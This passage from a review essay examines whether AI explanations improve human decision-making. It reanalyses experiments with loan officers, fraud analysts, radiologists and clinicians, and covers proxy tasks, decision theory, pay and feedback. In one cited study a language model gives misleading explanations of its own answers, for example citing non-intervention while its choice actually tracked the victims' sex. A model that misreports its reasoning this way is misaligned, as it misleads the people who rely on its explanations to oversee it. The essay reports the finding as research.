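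The detection rates apply to the defects the researchers planted. Success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. With only six tasks, the average success rate for other defects of this kind is uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. Dissanayake and colleagues note that short exercises and a controlled agent don't capture the scale of real software projects or today's more capable agents. Because no group saw a different explanation or interface, the experiment can't show whether ratings would identify the better of two designs.

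### When understanding the model is the goal

Some people need to know how a model behaves but don't use it to make individual decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies of image heatmaps, included proxy tasks for this reason, arguing that they can be highly informative for developers and safety evaluators. For example, an auditor may need to predict whether a loan model will reject self-employed applicants. A prediction test on realistic cases directly measures how well the auditor can do this.

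*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models that explain their own answers. A model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and say why. A predictor then guesses the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy divided by the largest gain possible. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%.

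Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, models' explanations of their own answers produced between 11% and 37% of the possible gain in predictors' accuracy. They also helped more than explanations that other models wrote for the same answers. But between 5% and 15% were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor guessed wrong after reading them. In one traffic dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of four women and gave a preference for not intervening as its reason, but it intervened when the researchers swapped the sexes.

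That study used five AI models as predictors, which makes large tests affordable but doesn't show what people would learn from the explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that an AI predictor can answer without using the explanation. Mayne and colleagues remove much of this problem by subtracting the predictor's score without the explanation from its score with it. This subtraction can't show whether a human auditor would read the explanation the same way.

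Baer and colleagues offer a more general defence of prediction tests. They call prediction a minimal requirement, because an explanation that can't help people predict the AI in a simple, controlled task is unlikely to improve decisions in practice. This is reasonable when the explanation is supposed to work by teaching people about the model, but explanations can also help in other ways. The most useful highlights in the paper-matching study marked the relevant passages without showing how the AI computed its scores, so they might have failed a test of how well people could predict the AI.

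A proxy task is more likely to be useful if it measures the step where the explanation is meant to help. For decision support, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can tell from an explanation that the AI's answer is uncertain. This is closer to what people need to know when deciding whether to overrule the AI, though this test too would have to be checked against real decisions.

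## Could the explanation have improved decisions in the task that was set?

A study can measure real decisions and still use a task in which the explanation couldn't improve them. If people already know the information in the explanation, or if that information could never change the best choice, even perfect use of it would not change their scores. Researchers can use decision theory to check for this before they show the explanation to anyone.

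### What an ideal decision-maker could gain

A decision problem has four parts. The states are the possible facts the person doesn't yet know, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The actions are the available choices. The scoring rule gives points to each combination of action and state. The information is whatever the person sees before choosing, and how often each piece of it occurs with each state.

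An ideal decision-maker knows those frequencies, works out the probability of each state and picks the action with the highest expected score. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, use this imaginary agent to measure what an explanation could add. Let D be the decisions people make with the AI's answer but no explanation, Z the explanation, and R the expected score of an ideal agent who sees whatever is in the brackets. Then:

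value of the explanation = R(D and Z) − R(D)

D stands in for what people already get from the AI's answer and their own knowledge.

Suppose an AI rejects 100 loan applicants, of whom 80 would have defaulted and 20 would have repaid. A loan officer can uphold or overrule each rejection, and scores one point for a right decision and nothing for a wrong one. If the officer can't tell the applicants apart, the best policy is to uphold every rejection, for an expected score of 0.80 per decision. The table shows three explanations, each of which truthfully gives a particular reason for some of the rejections.

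| Reason given | Rejections with this reason | Would have repaid | Would have repaid among the rest | Best expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 60 | 12 (20%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 0.80 |
| Short credit history | 40 | 16 (40%) | 4 of 60 (7%) | 0.80 |
| Missed payment | 20 | 14 (70%) | 6 of 80 (8%) | 0.88 |

Low income is equally common among the AI's right and wrong rejections, so it doesn't help the officer choose between them. A short credit history doubles the chance that the AI is wrong, but the AI is still more likely to be right, so the officer should uphold the rejection and the score doesn't change. A missed payment, perhaps one that banks often record in error, makes the AI more likely to be wrong than right. The officer should overrule those 20 rejections and uphold the rest, which scores 0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.925 = 0.88. This explanation raises the score by 0.08, or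 eight more right decisions in every hundred.

An officer who already spots wrongly recorded payments in the file would overrule those 20 anyway and gain nothing from the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove this more generally. Most explanation methods use only the details of the case and the AI's answer, so an ideal agent who has both can learn nothing more from the explanation. Such explanations can help only people who don't make full use of the case file, which in practice means nearly everyone.

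The explanation's value also depends on the scoring rule. If a bad loan costs three times as much as turning away a good customer, overruling those 20 rejections gains 14 units and loses 18. The officer should then uphold them all, so the missed-payment explanation has no value.

### Tasks that participants could not have solved

The officer can use the missed-payment explanation only if they know that such rejections are usually mistakes. Experiments often don't give participants facts of this kind. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers can't call a decision biased unless participants had enough information to work out the best one.

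One of their examples is an imaginary study of flight booking, in which participants learn that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy but not how common delays are. Suppose the AI is equally accurate on late and punctual flights, and that booking a late flight is as bad as avoiding a punctual one. If half of all flights are late, a prediction of "delayed" is right 80% of the time, and people should avoid the flight. If only one flight in ten is late, then out of 100 flights the AI flags 8 of the 10 late ones and 18 of the 90 punctual ones. Only 31% of the flagged flights (8 of 26) will be late, so people should book them. Participants who aren't told the rate of delays have to guess it, so a researcher who counts how often they follow wrong predictions is partly measuring those guesses.

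Scoring people against what actually happened can also make good decisions look bad. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain is likely hasn't made a bad decision if the day stays dry. Similarly, people who can't tell when an 80% accurate AI is wrong may do best to follow it every time. They will then accept all its errors, which counts as 100% over-reliance, even though no other policy would have scored higher.

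To see how common these gaps are, Hullman and colleagues reviewed 46 studies from the survey by Lai and colleagues, published at computing or computational linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2021. Two researchers divided the studies between them and discussed the difficult cases, so most classifications rest on one person's reading. Seven studies dealt only with perceptions or tastes, and the other 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions.

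| Did participants have enough information to find the best decision? | Studies (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Yes, in every condition | 7 |
| Yes, in some conditions | 3 |
| Paper too unclear to tell | 4 |
| No | 25 |

Only seven of the 39 clearly judged participants by the same rule that determined their pay. At least 14 paid everyone a flat fee.

A randomised comparison is still valid despite these gaps. If people with explanations outscored people with AI-only support, the explanations caused the gain, and Hullman and colleagues accept such conclusions. But the study can't show that the lower-scoring group reasoned badly, or how large the gain would have been if everyone had known the rate of delays.

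### Two experiments reanalysed

Knowing an explanation's ideal value helps researchers interpret a small effect. If the missed-payment explanation raises accuracy by one point in an experiment when an ideal user would have gained eight, participants left most of the benefit unused, and training or a clearer display might help. If the low-income explanation has no effect, these changes would not help, because even an ideal user could not have gained from it in that task.

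Guo and colleagues applied this reasoning to two published experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. The table shows how much explanations changed accuracy.

| Task and explanation | Change in accuracy (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
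| Deception: highlighted words | +10 | 7 to 13 |
| Deception: similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Deception: randomly highlighted words | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Sentiment, books: four kinds of explanation | 0 to +1 | within −1 to +2 |
| Sentiment, beer: four kinds of explanation | −2 to 0 | within −3 to +1 |

In the deception task, people's decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the useful information in the reviews. The highlights and the similar reviews alone could have supplied between 26% and 39% of what was missing. In the sentiment tasks, the explanations contained almost nothing that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, apart from one kind used with the book reviews. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted that explanations would fail in the sentiment experiment.

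A near-zero value for the sentiment explanations alone doesn't rule out better decisions, partly because an explanation can also help people use more of the information in the case itself. The same paper includes a medical example in which the explanations contain little new information but the patient's data contain a lot that the simulated doctors missed. The paper treats those data as a source of potential benefit.

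Accuracy also rose by 7 points with random highlights, which contain no information about whether a review is deceptive. Some of the gain from real highlights may therefore have come from closer reading, or from a greater willingness to follow the AI. If the groups were of similar size, the 3-point gap between real and random highlights is less than two standard errors, so it isn't clear that it mattered which words were highlighted.

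The estimates of ideal value are also rough. Every review is different, so an ideal agent trained on the raw texts would memorise the answers. To avoid this, Guo and colleagues sorted similar texts into clusters, so the estimates ignore any detail lost in the sorting. They also had to recreate the deception study's explanations because the dataset didn't include the originals. They did all this after the results were known, so the theory's fit with two experiments makes the method worth trying but doesn't show that it can predict which explanations will work.

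Their clearest case of unused information tested a language model, Qwen3-14B, rather than human participants. Qwen had to judge whether another model had been trained on toxic comments, using short descriptions of patterns active inside that model. Three descriptions held nearly all the information an ideal judge could use. Qwen's accuracy rose by only 2 points with three descriptions and 4 points with five, well short of what was possible.

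### How practice changes the value

An explanation can also become less useful as people learn the job. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online raters to check whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about it and gave a verdict. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, raters working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and raters shown its search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time (p = 0.023). Web quotations can help even an ideal user because they add facts that aren't in the sentence being checked. Displays that added the AI's reasoning and verdict didn't improve accuracy significantly, and they led raters to accept more of its errors.

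In a later wave, the same pool of raters had improved, with unaided accuracy across all sentences rising from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer produced a significant gain on the uncertain sentences, and the full display with reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy (p = 0.004). The definition predicts this when people's own knowledge grows, but Jain and colleagues didn't randomise practice, so other differences between the waves may have contributed.

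### Pay

A good explanation can go unused because reading it isn't worth the effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how effort makes it rational to accept an AI's answer. A person who wants to maximise earnings net of effort should accept it whenever:

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer pays 6 pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and the person values the effort of working the problem out at 1 penny. The last term is then 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Someone with an 80% chance of being right alone should accept the answer of an AI that is right only 65% of the time.

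Participants may also be paid too little to make reading an explanation worthwhile. The missed-payment explanation could prevent eight errors in every hundred decisions, so at 6 pence per right answer it is worth about half a penny per case. If reading it takes 12 seconds, that time is worth 3 pence to someone who values their time at £9 an hour. A sensible participant would skip it, and the study would find no effect, even though an employee who handles expensive loans might read every explanation.

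*Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers on online workers who made decisions with AI. Between 36 and 41 of them described a base payment and no bonus (the published counts differ). Most teams didn't explain how they chose the amount they paid.

Experiments confirm that pay changes how people use AI, but the direction of the change depends on the task. *Incentives, Framing, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Greiner, Grünwald and colleagues, 2024) found that people relied more on an algorithm when their pay depended on performance, in a price-estimation task with almost 1,500 participants. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), each participant was offered a low bonus for half of the tasks and a high bonus for the other half, and over-reliance was lower with the high bonus. This experiment is the most relevant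 of those on pay because it also compared explanations with the AI's prediction alone.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people obscure film questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. In three experiments with about 2,500 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. Among people with access to the AI, these stakes raised the share of right answers from 7–11% to 14–17%. In the two experiments where people chose whether to consult the AI, they did so less often when money was at stake. People without the AI did much better in those two experiments under the same stakes, getting 27% and 33% right. Because the AI was almost always wrong, anything that made people use it less would have looked like an improvement, so the experiments don't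 show whether higher pay helps people tell good advice from bad.

Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to think for themselves. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images with an AI's help. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus a 3-pence bonus for solving the image without accepting the AI's answer. For the last group the bonus was 6 pence, but only on images where the AI was unsure. The first group accepted 50.5% of their answers from the AI, compared with 13.0% and 19.9% in the groups with bonuses. This difference overstates how much less the bonus groups relied on the AI, because participants admitted clicking "solve" and then entering the AI's answer to collect the bonus.

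The paper also reports that targeted bonuses significantly improved accuracy, from 64.3% to 65.3%, but its statistics don't support this claim. With 60 people per group, the published effect of 0.09 standard deviations gives a t statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of about 0.5. The paper reports 5.04, which would require more than 6,000 people per group with an effect that size. The fall in acceptance is large enough to be credible despite this problem.

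### Feedback

Feedback (being told the right answer after each decision) can teach people what an explanation implies about the AI's reliability. The loan officer might discover that rejections for missed payments are usually mistakes. But learning this takes many cases. Over 30 rejections, the officer would see about six for missed payments, and there is roughly a one-in-four chance that three or fewer of those six would be mistakes.

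In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis to see whether feedback mattered. A typical study had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback. Only ten gave feedback in any condition, and none randomised it.

A positive number in the table means that people and AI together beat the better of the two alone.

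| Conditions with explanations | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

The difference is 0.60, with an interval from 0 to 0.94. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can use feedback to check the AI's reliability. This is plausible, but the 24 effect sizes come from at most ten studies, which may also have used easier tasks or weaker AI systems than the rest. The difference stayed in the same direction when the researchers adjusted for other study features one at a time, though these adjustments can't account for every way the studies differed.

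The table also doesn't show how much explanations add to AI-only support, which would require comparing the two among people who all received feedback. For conditions without explanations, the Bayes factor for an influence of feedback was 0.59, too close to 1 to show that feedback makes no difference there. Berger and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

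In a recent experiment, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The assistant's wrong answers still lowered accuracy when participants received both feedback and payment for each right answer. Because participants received the two together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

### Can one score represent what people want?

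People use explanations for purposes that a scoring rule may leave out. Readers of Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* raised several. A radiologist who is legally responsible for a diagnosis may refuse to use an AI that gives no reasons, however accurate it is. An AI might correctly advise a student against majoring in physics because she would probably regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, she may enrol anyway out of principle, and the explanation would count as harmful if her decision were scored by regret.

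When people agree on which outcomes matter but not on how much each matters, researchers can calculate the explanation's value under many scoring rules. In the loan example, the missed-payment explanation has value when a bad loan costs between about 0.08 and 2.3 times as much as turning away a good customer. Lenders usually lose far more on a default than they earn from a repaid loan, so a study that scored simple accuracy would find a benefit that most lenders would not get. Guo and colleagues propose taking the worst case over a family of scoring rules. Taken literally, this is too strict, because some rules make one error so much more costly than the other that hardly any evidence would change the decision. A range of costs that real lenders would recognise is more useful.

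Hullman and colleagues also dispute the suggestion that vague instructions let people bring their real goals into the laboratory. Someone booking an imaginary flight, for example, has no real meeting to get to. If the researcher doesn't say what counts as a good decision, participants will guess, and their guesses may not resemble their goals in life. Researchers can still study what people value, as long as they don't then call some of the choices mistakes.

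This is a good reply for studies that claim to measure better decisions, but it doesn't cover the radiologist or the student. Hullman agrees that explanations can be valuable when the scoring rule misses something important. Those benefits need their own measures, such as whether professionals adopt the tool or whether rejected applicants find grounds for appeal, because a null result on accuracy can't show whether they exist.

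Professionals also bring knowledge that isn't in the study's instructions, so researchers can't list everything an ideal user in their position would know. Hullman and colleagues suggest asking for each person's own answer before showing the AI's, and treating that answer as part of the available information. The best possible score then reflects what the person already knew, though making people commit to an answer first may change how they use the AI.

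## Do results from volunteers and laboratories hold for experts at work?

A volunteer in an online experiment judges a few dozen cases for a small payment and never sees the consequences, while a professional may judge hundreds of cases a week and have a manager who counts the errors. The table lists the main differences between the two settings and their likely effects on people who make decisions with AI.

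| Change from experiment to job | Likely direction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Experts replace volunteers | Explanations tell them less that is new, but they can better recognise a bad one | Mixed results across tasks |
| AI errors and positive cases become rare | People miss a larger share of them | Good for visual search, lacking for explanations |
| Mistakes have real costs | Depends on the task | Experiments that vary pay |
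| Time is short | Less reading of explanations | Professionals' own accounts |
| People can escalate a case | Fewer forced guesses, at a cost in time | One study |
| Practice and feedback continue for months | Could go either way | Few trials measure it |
| No researcher is watching | Less checking | Interviews after one study |

A change in participants or setting that raises or lowers everyone's performance doesn't bias a comparison between explanations and AI-only support, because it affects both groups. The comparison is misleading only if the change alters how much explanations add. Detecting such an interaction takes a much larger study. The closest thing to a test is a pair of studies in which the same professionals did the same job under two designs.

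### The same three analysts, twice

An online merchant used a model to score every payment for fraud risk from 0 to 1,000. It approved payments below 500 automatically, declined those above 617 and sent most of the rest to human analysts. Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, gave three professional analysts payments from this middle range in three stages. The analysts saw only the raw data in the first stage, the model's score as well in the second, and an explanation as well in the third.

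Each explanation listed, in red or green, the six features that had moved the score most. Each came from one of three methods. TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for models built from decision trees, TreeInterpreter adds up how the estimate changes at each branch of a tree, and LIME fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of the payment. The methods often produced different explanations for the same score, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared only 23.5% of their features.

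The analysts were right 62% of the time with the raw data, 51% with the score and 57% to 60% with explanations. The drop from 62% to 51% was significant at the study's lenient threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the partial recovery with explanations was not. Amarasinghe and colleagues later wrongly described that recovery as statistically significant.

Half the payments in the first study were fraudulent, though the true share among reviewed payments is about 15%. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the 15% rate in a second study and had the same analysts judge payments they had not seen. They also let the analysts escalate doubtful payments, measured lost revenue as well as accuracy, and raised the number of payments in each arm from 200 or 300 to 500. They added two placebo explanations, one listing randomly chosen features and one listing irrelevant facts such as the last two digits of an IP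 address.

| Shown with the payment data | Frauds caught | Good payments wrongly blocked | Revenue lost | Seconds per payment | Seconds without the escalation charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 | 44 |
| Score | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 | 38 |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 38.4% | 10.6% | 9.7% | 67 | 48 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 40.5% | 12.1% | 10.0% | 66 | 49 |
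| Score and LIME | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 | 42 |
| Score and random features | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 | 49 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 29.9% | 9.5% | 9.7% | 62 | 53 |

None of the three real explanations differed significantly from the score alone in revenue lost, accuracy or frauds caught. The slowdown mentioned earlier was significant with TreeSHAP (16 seconds, p = 0.01) and TreeInterpreter (14 seconds, p = 0.03). Yet the analysts said they were sure of more of their decisions with a real explanation (27% to 36%) than with the score alone (24%). They were sure most often with LIME, the condition in which the merchant lost the most revenue.

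With placebo explanations, the analysts' confidence fell back to about where it was with the score alone. The analysts could therefore tell a sensible explanation from a meaningless one, but the difference didn't show in their decisions.

The last column of the table is a recalculation that leaves out the senior analyst's time. Amarasinghe and colleagues added ten minutes for every escalated payment to represent that work, and their published times and p-values are consistent only if the times include those minutes. Without them, the score saved the analysts 6 seconds of their own time instead of 28. The real explanations slowed them by 4 to 11 seconds, and the placebos by 11 to 15. The slowdown probably comes from looking at any extra panel, whether or not its content makes sense.

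### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Amarasinghe and colleagues call their conclusion drastically different from the earlier one, and take this as proof that small design choices matter. Much of the difference comes from the share of good payments in the sample, which rose from half to 85%. The analysts approved most payments in both studies, so this change was bound to raise their accuracy.

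The first study's results can be reweighted to the realistic fraud rate of 15%. With the raw data, the analysts caught 35.9% of frauds and wrongly blocked 15.7% of good payments, which means they were right about the other 84.3%. At a 15% fraud rate, their accuracy would have been 0.15 × 35.9 + 0.85 × 84.3, or 77.0%.

| Shown with the payment data | First study, as published | First study, reweighted to 15% fraud | Second study |
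|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.0% | 77.0% | 76.6% |
| Score | 51.0% | 72.1% | 82.2% |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 79.5% | 81.9% |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 78.1% | 80.9% |
| Score and LIME | 58.6% | 80.5% | 83.2% |

After reweighting, the two studies agree to within three points in four of the five rows. In the score-only condition, they differ by ten points (p ≈ 0.01, not corrected for choosing the largest of five differences). The added effect of explanation is measured against this condition, so one weak result from about 200 payments made all three explanations look helpful in the first study. A direct test of whether the average added effect differed between the studies gives p ≈ 0.08.

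Chance may also have contributed through an uneven split of fraud between the arms. The published percentages imply that the first study's score-only arm contained 104 frauds in 196 payments, and the raw-data arm 92 in 200. With equal shares of fraud, the 11-point fall in accuracy that Jesus and colleagues attributed to the score would shrink to about 7 points.

The second study didn't reproduce the first study's ranking of the explanations either, although the same three analysts took part in both. In the first study, they worked fastest with TreeInterpreter and slowest with LIME, which they also liked least. In the second, they worked faster with LIME than with the other two methods and rated it highest. A single study is therefore a poor basis for choosing between these methods.

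### What 75 frauds can show

The second study is the more realistic of the two, but its null results are weak. An arm of 500 payments with a 15% fraud rate contains about 75 frauds. The analysts caught 49.3% of them with the score alone and 38.4% with TreeSHAP, a gap of 10.9 points. The standard error of that gap is:

√(0.493 × 0.507/75 + 0.384 × 0.616/75) = 0.081, or 8.1 points

The 95% interval therefore runs from about −5 to +27 points (p = 0.18). TreeSHAP may have led the analysts to miss an additional quarter of all frauds, or it may have helped them slightly. Detecting a true gap of 10.9 points with 80% power would take about 320 frauds per arm, which means more than 2,100 payments.

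A gap of that size would matter to the merchant. Amarasinghe and colleagues valued a missed fraud at three times the payment and a wrongly blocked customer at 0.8 times the payment. In 1,000 reviewed payments of equal value, TreeSHAP would lead to about 16 more missed frauds and raise lost revenue by about 1.4 percentage points, from 8.9%.

The study couldn't reliably detect a change of 1.4 points in revenue either. The margin of error on a difference in lost revenue would be about 3 points either way if every payment were worth the same amount, and unequal payments make it wider. For TreeSHAP, the smallest equivalence margin that the revenue result could support is about 3.4 points, more than a third of all the revenue lost. The appendix to the preprint by Amarasinghe and colleagues gives power only for decision time, on the grounds that revenue showed no significant difference. But readers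 need to know what difference the study could have detected in order to interpret that null result.

The order of the arms is another problem, because TreeSHAP was the first explanation and the two placebos came last. The analysts became more lenient as the experiment went on, approving 72% of payments with the raw data, 81% with the score and nearly 86% with the placebos. All five arms with an extra panel, including the two with meaningless panels, had lower catch rates than the score alone. Extra panels may distract analysts from fraud, or the analysts may have become more lenient over time because nobody told them which frauds they had missed, and the design can't separate these two causes.

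The study had only three analysts. The researchers adjusted for each analyst's average speed, but that doesn't show how other analysts would respond to explanations. With three people, a 95% confidence interval for the average effect on analysts in general extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with about two in a large sample. If TreeSHAP had slowed the three by 4, 14 and 30 seconds, the average would be 16 seconds, but the interval would run from −17 to +49. These three were all the analysts available, so the results are better evidence about this merchant than about fraud analysts elsewhere.

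The experiment still differed from the analysts' real work. In interviews, one analyst described it as much less stressful than live work because there were fewer payments to review in the same time. Another double-checked the explanations, which the researchers suspect analysts might not do in live work. Analysts also get regular feedback on their mistakes at work, but got none in the experiment. Nobody has shown that these explanations help fraud analysts, and they could still do enough harm to matter.

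### When the thing to find is rare

Adding extra frauds, tumours or AI errors to an experiment can change how people search. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, three or four in every 1,000 women screened in North America have breast cancer, while a standard laboratory search task has a target in half its trials.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, compared how well radiologists detected cancer at work and in a laboratory. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a hospital practice. The radiologists had agreed to take part but didn't know which cases were planted. They missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, where half the women had cancer, and missed 12%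 of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

The 18-point difference has a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 31 points. But the setting changed along with the frequency of cancer, so we can't attribute the whole difference to rarity. An experiment on a simulated baggage check tested the effect of rarity itself, though not with professionals. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that people missed four times as large a share of targets when the researchers cut the proportion of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%.

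The fraud analysts don't fit this pattern. With the score alone, they caught 49% of frauds when fraud was rarer and 25% when it was more common. They got no feedback in the first study, so they may never have noticed that half the payments were fraudulent. By the second study they had more practice, and that study also counted every escalated fraud as caught.

If people also miss a larger share of AI errors when the errors are rare, catch rates measured in the laboratory will be higher than those at work. The mammography and baggage experiments didn't test whether explanations help more or less when errors are rare.

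### Radiologists in the clinic and in the laboratory

Experts can perform worse in the laboratory than at work. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), nine experienced radiologists read mammograms in the clinic and later reread them in the laboratory. They did significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, found the opposite with ten expert readers, whose scores tended to be higher on test sets than in the original clinical reports. They say the results conflict because readers in earlier studies had extra images or computer-aided detection in the clinic but not in the laboratory.

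The way Soh and colleagues chose their cases offers another explanation. Each reader's set was meant to contain ten cancers that the reader had found in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, which fixed the clinical score for cancers at about 50%. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of finding any given cancer on each reading. That reader would score about 80% on rereading the set, compared with 50% in the clinic, even if the laboratory made no difference. Cancers differ in difficulty, so the real distortion would be smaller, but it would be in the same direction as the reported result.

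Where readers take a test seems to matter less than the cases and the information available to them. *Radiologist Self-training* compared 325 test-set readings at workshops with 237 at clinics and found no significant overall difference, although the radiologists chose their own setting. Soh and colleagues also found similar agreement with the original reports whether readers took the test in a clinic or a laboratory.

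All these studies compare levels of performance. None randomised AI explanations, so they can't show whether an explanation that helps in a laboratory would also help in a clinic. But they are a good reason to distrust laboratory forecasts such as "doctors will catch 80% of AI errors".

### Medical staff with a wrong AI

Larger experiments with medical participants did assign explanations at random, using written cases instead of live patients. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one, published in 2023, in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. About half saw only the AI's ratings, and the others also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the AI. Each clinician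 saw three cases with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one.

| Support | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73.0% (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard AI with heatmaps | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased AI with heatmaps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased AI, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The researchers concluded that explanations did not mitigate the harm, but their data support only the narrower claim that heatmaps did not come close to removing it. The interval includes a recovery of 7 points, which would be well over half of the loss. Each clinician also saw only a handful of cases, so the results may depend on which patients the researchers chose.

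This is still a much better test than the one with five anaesthetists, because it included a condition that showed the AI's answer without an explanation. It also shows that clinical training gave little protection against a biased AI, which lowered clinicians' accuracy from 73% unaided to about 62%.

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right, which was 73% of the time, and lowered it when the AI was wrong.

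Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the AI errs, which changes at work. In the experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time, so the 6.3-point gain on its correct answers added 4.6 points to overall accuracy (0.73 × 6.3). Explanations would lower overall accuracy only if they reduced accuracy on the AI's errors by more than 17 points (4.6/0.27). If the AI were right 95% of the time and the gain were still 6.3 points, no loss on its errors could outweigh the gain. A hospital's average accuracy could then rise while its staff caught fewer of the AI's mistakes.

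### Experts who gained from explanations

By contrast, *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* concludes that heatmaps improved experts' work. It reports the factory experiment described earlier and a second experiment of the same design, in which radiologists decided whether chest X-rays showed lung lesions. In both, experts were randomly assigned to see either the AI's score alone or the score with a heatmap.

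These tasks suit explanations better than fraud review does. When a heatmap marks a spot on a circuit board, the inspector can see at once whether there is a defect there. A fraud analyst who reads that an account's age raised the risk score still has to decide whether this particular customer is committing fraud. The clinicians with the biased AI also had heatmaps, but a highlighted area on an X-ray doesn't show which of three diseases caused the patient's symptoms. The results are consistent with explanations helping more when experts can easily check them, but nobody has tested this by varying how easy they are to check.

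Experts may also let an explanation replace their own checking. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people using a prototype that recommends changes to hospital rotas. Their attention moved towards the explanation and away from the shift plan they were deciding about. They welcomed the explanations, but the study found no significant change in how often they accepted the advice or how confident they were.

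Experts may benefit less from explanations than crowdworkers do, but this is still only a reasonable guess. Experts have less to learn from an explanation, but they are also better able to use the information in it. Pooled comparisons of the two groups mostly compare people who did different tasks. Ideally, crowdworkers and experts would do the same task in one experiment, with explanations assigned at random in both groups, and the experiment would be repeated on a range of tasks.

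### Explanations randomised in the field

Few field experiments randomise the explanation rather than the whole AI tool. One practical reason, mentioned by Chen and Talwalkar, is that the fraud analysts in their study had to take time out from regular work to participate.

The clearest example is *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to an innovation competition. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI recommendation, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale. According to an earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024), 72 of the evaluators were experts and 156 were community screeners, and the entries proposed solutions to a health equity problem.

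Both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it. Adding rationales made screeners follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions over the recommendation alone. Screeners followed the AI most readily when it advised rejection, and the researchers saw signs that rationales led them to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential, which is a serious problem in a competition meant to find new ideas.

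The finding on compliance is more secure than the finding on quality. If the 3,002 decisions were split evenly between the three conditions and scored as right or wrong, the margin of error on a difference in quality would be about 4 percentage points either way, even if we treat every decision as independent. The study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss from the rationales. But like the studies of clinicians and fraud analysts, it did not find that explanations significantly improved experts' decisions over AI-only support.

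Higher stakes may also change whether people look at an explanation. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders with an AI that predicted default. When their bonus depended on repayment, they asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. An experiment that shows everyone the explanation would not detect this avoidance.

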